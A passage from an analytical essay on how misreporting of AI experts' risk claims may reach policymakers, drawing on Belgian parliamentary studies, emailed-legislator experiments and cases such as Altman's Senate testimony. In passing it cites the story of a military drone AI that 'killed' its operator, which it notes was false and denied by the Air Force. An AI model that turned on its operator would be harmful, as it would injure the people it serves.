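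The evidence therefore does not show whether misreporting makes the public too worried or not worried enough. The only available benchmark is expert opinion, and Hinton and LeCun differ more from each other on the chance of extinction than a reader who puts it at 11% differs from the median researcher.

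## What does misreporting do to policymakers' understanding?

Politicians can check a news story about an AI expert more easily than most readers can, because they have staff and can ask the expert to come and explain. But they also have far more to read. For *Surviving Information Overload*, Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) interviewed seven Belgian party leaders and seven ministers about how they cope with the volume of information.

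Staff filtered some of the information before it reached the politician. One minister made his staff write every note to a template with standard sentences. The politicians then applied their own rules of thumb. Party leaders tended to look for information that fitted their ideology, and ministers concentrated on a few projects. Some politicians let information wait. One party leader rarely read email on holiday and reckoned that 80% of it no longer mattered after two weeks.

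These habits could remove press errors or add to them. A well-informed adviser may notice that a headline has exaggerated an expert's claim, but the "if" in a claim can easily be lost when someone shortens the story to fit a template. Waiting helps only if a correction follows, and the newspapers in Maier's study corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources had found factual errors. Fourteen interviews are enough to show that these habits exist, but not to estimate how common they are.

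One minister told Walgrave and Dejaeghere that "there is proof for everything out there", with credible sources on both sides. A politician who has heard from both Yampolskiy and LeCun may feel the same about AI and pick whichever expert suits the party, even if the news reports both of them accurately.

### What politicians want from the news

According to Van Aelst and Walgrave's *Information and Arena* (2016), politicians use the news to learn about problems, what voters seem to care about and what rival politicians are doing. They also use it as material for debate, and prominent coverage gives them a chance to act while people are paying attention.

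How much a reporting error matters depends on what a policymaker uses the story for. A senator trying to judge whether AI is dangerous needs to know the conditions an expert attached to a warning, while one trying to predict whether voters will ask about AI cares more about how prominent the story is. For that second purpose, a misreported poll could do more harm than a misquoted scientist, because a politician may have only the headline to go on when judging whether voters are terrified of AI.

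Politicians have even less reason to check a story they want to use in debate, because a missing qualifier often makes it more useful for an attack. Sevenans, Walgrave and Vos (2015), in *Research from Belgium shows that partisan, rather than policy goals…*, found that Belgian politicians respond to news mainly for partisan reasons and use negative stories to attack opponents.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a politician learned anything from the news. Sevenans (2017), in *Why Political Elites Respond to the Media*, looked into four questions that members of one Belgian governing party asked in parliament in 2015, each apparently prompted by an article in the newspaper *De Tijd*:

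- One member was surprised by an investigative report on the State Security service and questioned the minister that day.
- Another read that a ban on night work was costing Belgium 8,300 jobs in online shopping, and said the idea would not otherwise have come to mind.
- A third had already seen a police report about a rival's behaviour on a deportation flight. She arranged for a minister's office to give the story to the press in the morning so that she could ask about it in the afternoon.
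- The fourth knew about the election crisis in Burundi from contacts there and would have asked anyway.

Only the first two politicians got their information from the newspaper, so only they could have been misled by it. A researcher who just matched articles with questions would still count four cases of media influence.

### How often the news comes first

Sevenans also surveyed 376 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Each looked at seven recent front-page stories and said whether they had known about the matter before the media covered it and whether they had acted on it. The table gives the share of stories that led to action.

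| Country | Question or debate, story was new | Question or debate, already knew | Work on a bill, story was new | Work on a bill, already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 6% | 21% | 2% | 10% |
| Canada | 8% | 29% | 3% | 9% |
| Israel | 27% | 48% | 4% | 21% |

Politicians already knew about 66% of the stories they raised in parliament and 73% of those that led them to work on a bill. This suggests that most parliamentary responses to the news don't depend on the news for the basic facts. It doesn't prove that knowing more makes politicians act, since someone who specialises in a subject is likely both to hear about it early and to ask questions about it.

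Opposition politicians seem more willing to act on something they have just read. Sevenans estimated that they raised 8% of the stories that were new to them, compared with 2% for members of governing parties. The evidence that prior knowledge matters less to the opposition is fairly weak, though, because chance alone would produce a difference like this about 7% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate for AI. If 17% of AI risk stories misstate their main expert, as estimated earlier, and 34% of the stories that politicians raise are new to them, then about 6% (0.17 × 0.34) of the questions prompted by AI risk stories would come from a politician who first learned of the matter from a faulty account. The true figure could be higher, because members of parliament probably hear less about AI research in advance than about domestic politics. It would be 17% if every AI story were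 new to them. Politicians who had already heard of a forecast may also not know what the forecaster said.

### Newspaper or email

Experts who want to avoid reporters could write to politicians directly. Sevenans's *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention* tested how much attention they would lose by doing so, in an experiment with 410 Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians. The politicians saw three invented items about housing, education and diversity, each from an expert body such as a university. Each item had the same subject line whether it appeared as a newspaper article or a personal email, and the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to look at the rest.

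The newspaper version scored 0.59 points higher, and the average across all the items was about 6. The subject mattered more than the channel, since politicians were clearly less interested in the item on diversity than in the other two. Being in the news therefore helps a little, at least when politicians rate what they would do.

Many policymakers never open emails about research. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really* describes five science emails that researchers sent to about 3,000 American state legislators in the summer of 2020. The legislators worked on health and family issues and the emails went out during a pandemic, yet 46% of the legislators opened none of the five.

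### The Schiff and Schiff experiment

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested what gets legislators to engage with information about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, almost all of those in office. Each legislator was randomly sent one of six messages. The messages contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only some background on the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects.

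The stories briefly described real cases, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports in its abstract that, compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. It concludes only that stories were just as effective as expert information. The percentages are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 5% of the control group engaged, for example, the rates would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 1.4 points, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

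Among legislators of both parties, messages about ethics worked as well as messages about competition. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, which Schiff and Schiff see as a dilemma because the legislatures that most need outside information were less likely to take it up. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws also engaged more.

Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports on five later randomised trials about substance use, which also favoured stories. In each trial, researchers sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to lawmakers who had championed the issue.

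Neither team tested misreporting. Schiff and Schiff did not send anyone a distorted story, and a click shows that a legislator was interested, but not what the legislator came to believe. Still, if legislators are as likely to click on a striking case as on a fact sheet, as their result suggests, the false story about the drone that "killed" its operator might have attracted as much interest as an accurate briefing.

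### What legislators think about AI

In December 2021, the same two researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI policy. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) analysed the answers from the 129 offices in 44 states that took part. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for some fairly controversial regulation.

The survey is a poor guide to what legislators believe about AI risk today. Its response rate was under 2%, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. Jacobson and colleagues found that they resembled state legislators in general, apart from including slightly more Republicans, but that comparison can't show whether their opinions about AI were typical. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023, and the researchers think cooperation between the parties has since become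 harder.

As with the public, a better test of misreporting would be to ask legislators what they think AI researchers believe and where they learned it. If legislators who relied on the news were less accurate than those who relied on briefings, that would be some evidence that the news had misled them, although legislators who get briefings may know more to begin with.

### Four cases from the public record

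Politicians sometimes quote AI experts in public, so what they say can be compared with the original. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At a Senate hearing in May 2023 where Altman was a witness, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the sentence correctly, then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind.

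Altman's post was about machines that might kill everyone, but he answered the senator's question about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world, which was still much vaguer than his post. The post was quoted correctly at every step, and no reporter caused the senator's misunderstanding. Altman was there to correct it, but his answers did not fully clear it up.

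Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did better in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. She read out the one-sentence extinction statement in full and accurately attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts, though some listeners may have taken the signatories' view for that of the whole field.

In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo but had not listened to Douthat's recent podcast interview with him. Kokotajlo had published *AI 2027* the month before. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He didn't summarise the forecast, so his answers don't show how well he had understood it. But by his own account he read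 the paper itself, which avoided any changes an interviewer or reporter might have made.

The drone story also led to an official statement. The Air Force knew whether it had run the simulation, and within hours it denied having done so. Officials can usually spot an error about their own work, but they lack that advantage when a newspaper misstates a university researcher's views on superintelligence.

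None of the four cases shows a reporter's mistake misleading a politician. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because four prominent cases are a tiny sample and politicians often don't say where they read something. A more systematic check would search several years of hearing transcripts for the names of the most quoted AI researchers and compare each mention with the original source and the news coverage.

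### Ways around the press

Experts can reach a government without a reporter by testifying, advising officials or briefing legislative staff. When they testify, their written statement enters the record with every condition intact. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) describes congressional staff as a critical link between members and scientific knowledge, since they draft laws and make recommendations.

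Governments also commission scientific reports. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has room to explain uncertainty and disagreement that a news story would leave out. But it is long, and a minister who reads only a newspaper's account of it still relies on a reporter.

Companies and campaign groups also try to influence policymakers directly. Veeraraghavan and Dinesh, in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, tracked lobbying meetings and spending on US federal AI policy and found evidence of strong industry influence. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported in March that some Democratic state lawmakers exchange bill language and notes on lobbying in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". At the time, political groups that want lighter regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates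 who supported tougher rules.

Policymakers who learn experts' views from sources other than the press can still be misinformed. A lobbyist has a stronger motive than most reporters to leave out an inconvenient condition on an expert's claim, and outsiders rarely see what a lobbyist says in a private meeting. If a legislator shares a mistaken summary in a group chat, colleagues in other states may copy the mistake into their own bills, and the expert may never find out.

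### Do press errors matter, then?

The case that misreports matter little rests on these direct routes and on Sevenans's finding that politicians already knew about most of the news they acted on. It also fits the political scientist John Kingdon's 1973 observation, recounted by Sevenans, that the media were not important in how members of the US Congress voted but were crucial in which issues they voted on. By the time AI legislation comes to a vote, members have usually had hearings, staff advice and a good deal of lobbying. Jacobson and colleagues studied early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and found that deference to non-partisan experts helped make compromise between the parties possible.

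However, news coverage may influence which experts reach policymakers directly. Van Aelst and Walgrave argue that coverage shows politicians which people are in the public eye. In AI news, a small group of scholars gets most of the attention, so a committee that picked its witnesses from the newspapers would hear mostly from that group.

News coverage plausibly helps researchers get invited to testify, but none of the studies here measured whether it does. Well-known researchers may get both the coverage and the invitations because of their work, in which case the coverage adds little. Someone could test this by matching researchers with similar publication records and checking whether those who appeared in the news were more likely to testify in the following year.

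If coverage does affect whom committees invite to testify, whom reporters quote probably matters more than how accurately they quote them, because an expert who testifies can correct a misquotation. But a bad enough error could keep someone from being invited. An aide who knew Kokotajlo only from Inc.'s story about the end of the world might well leave him off the witness list.
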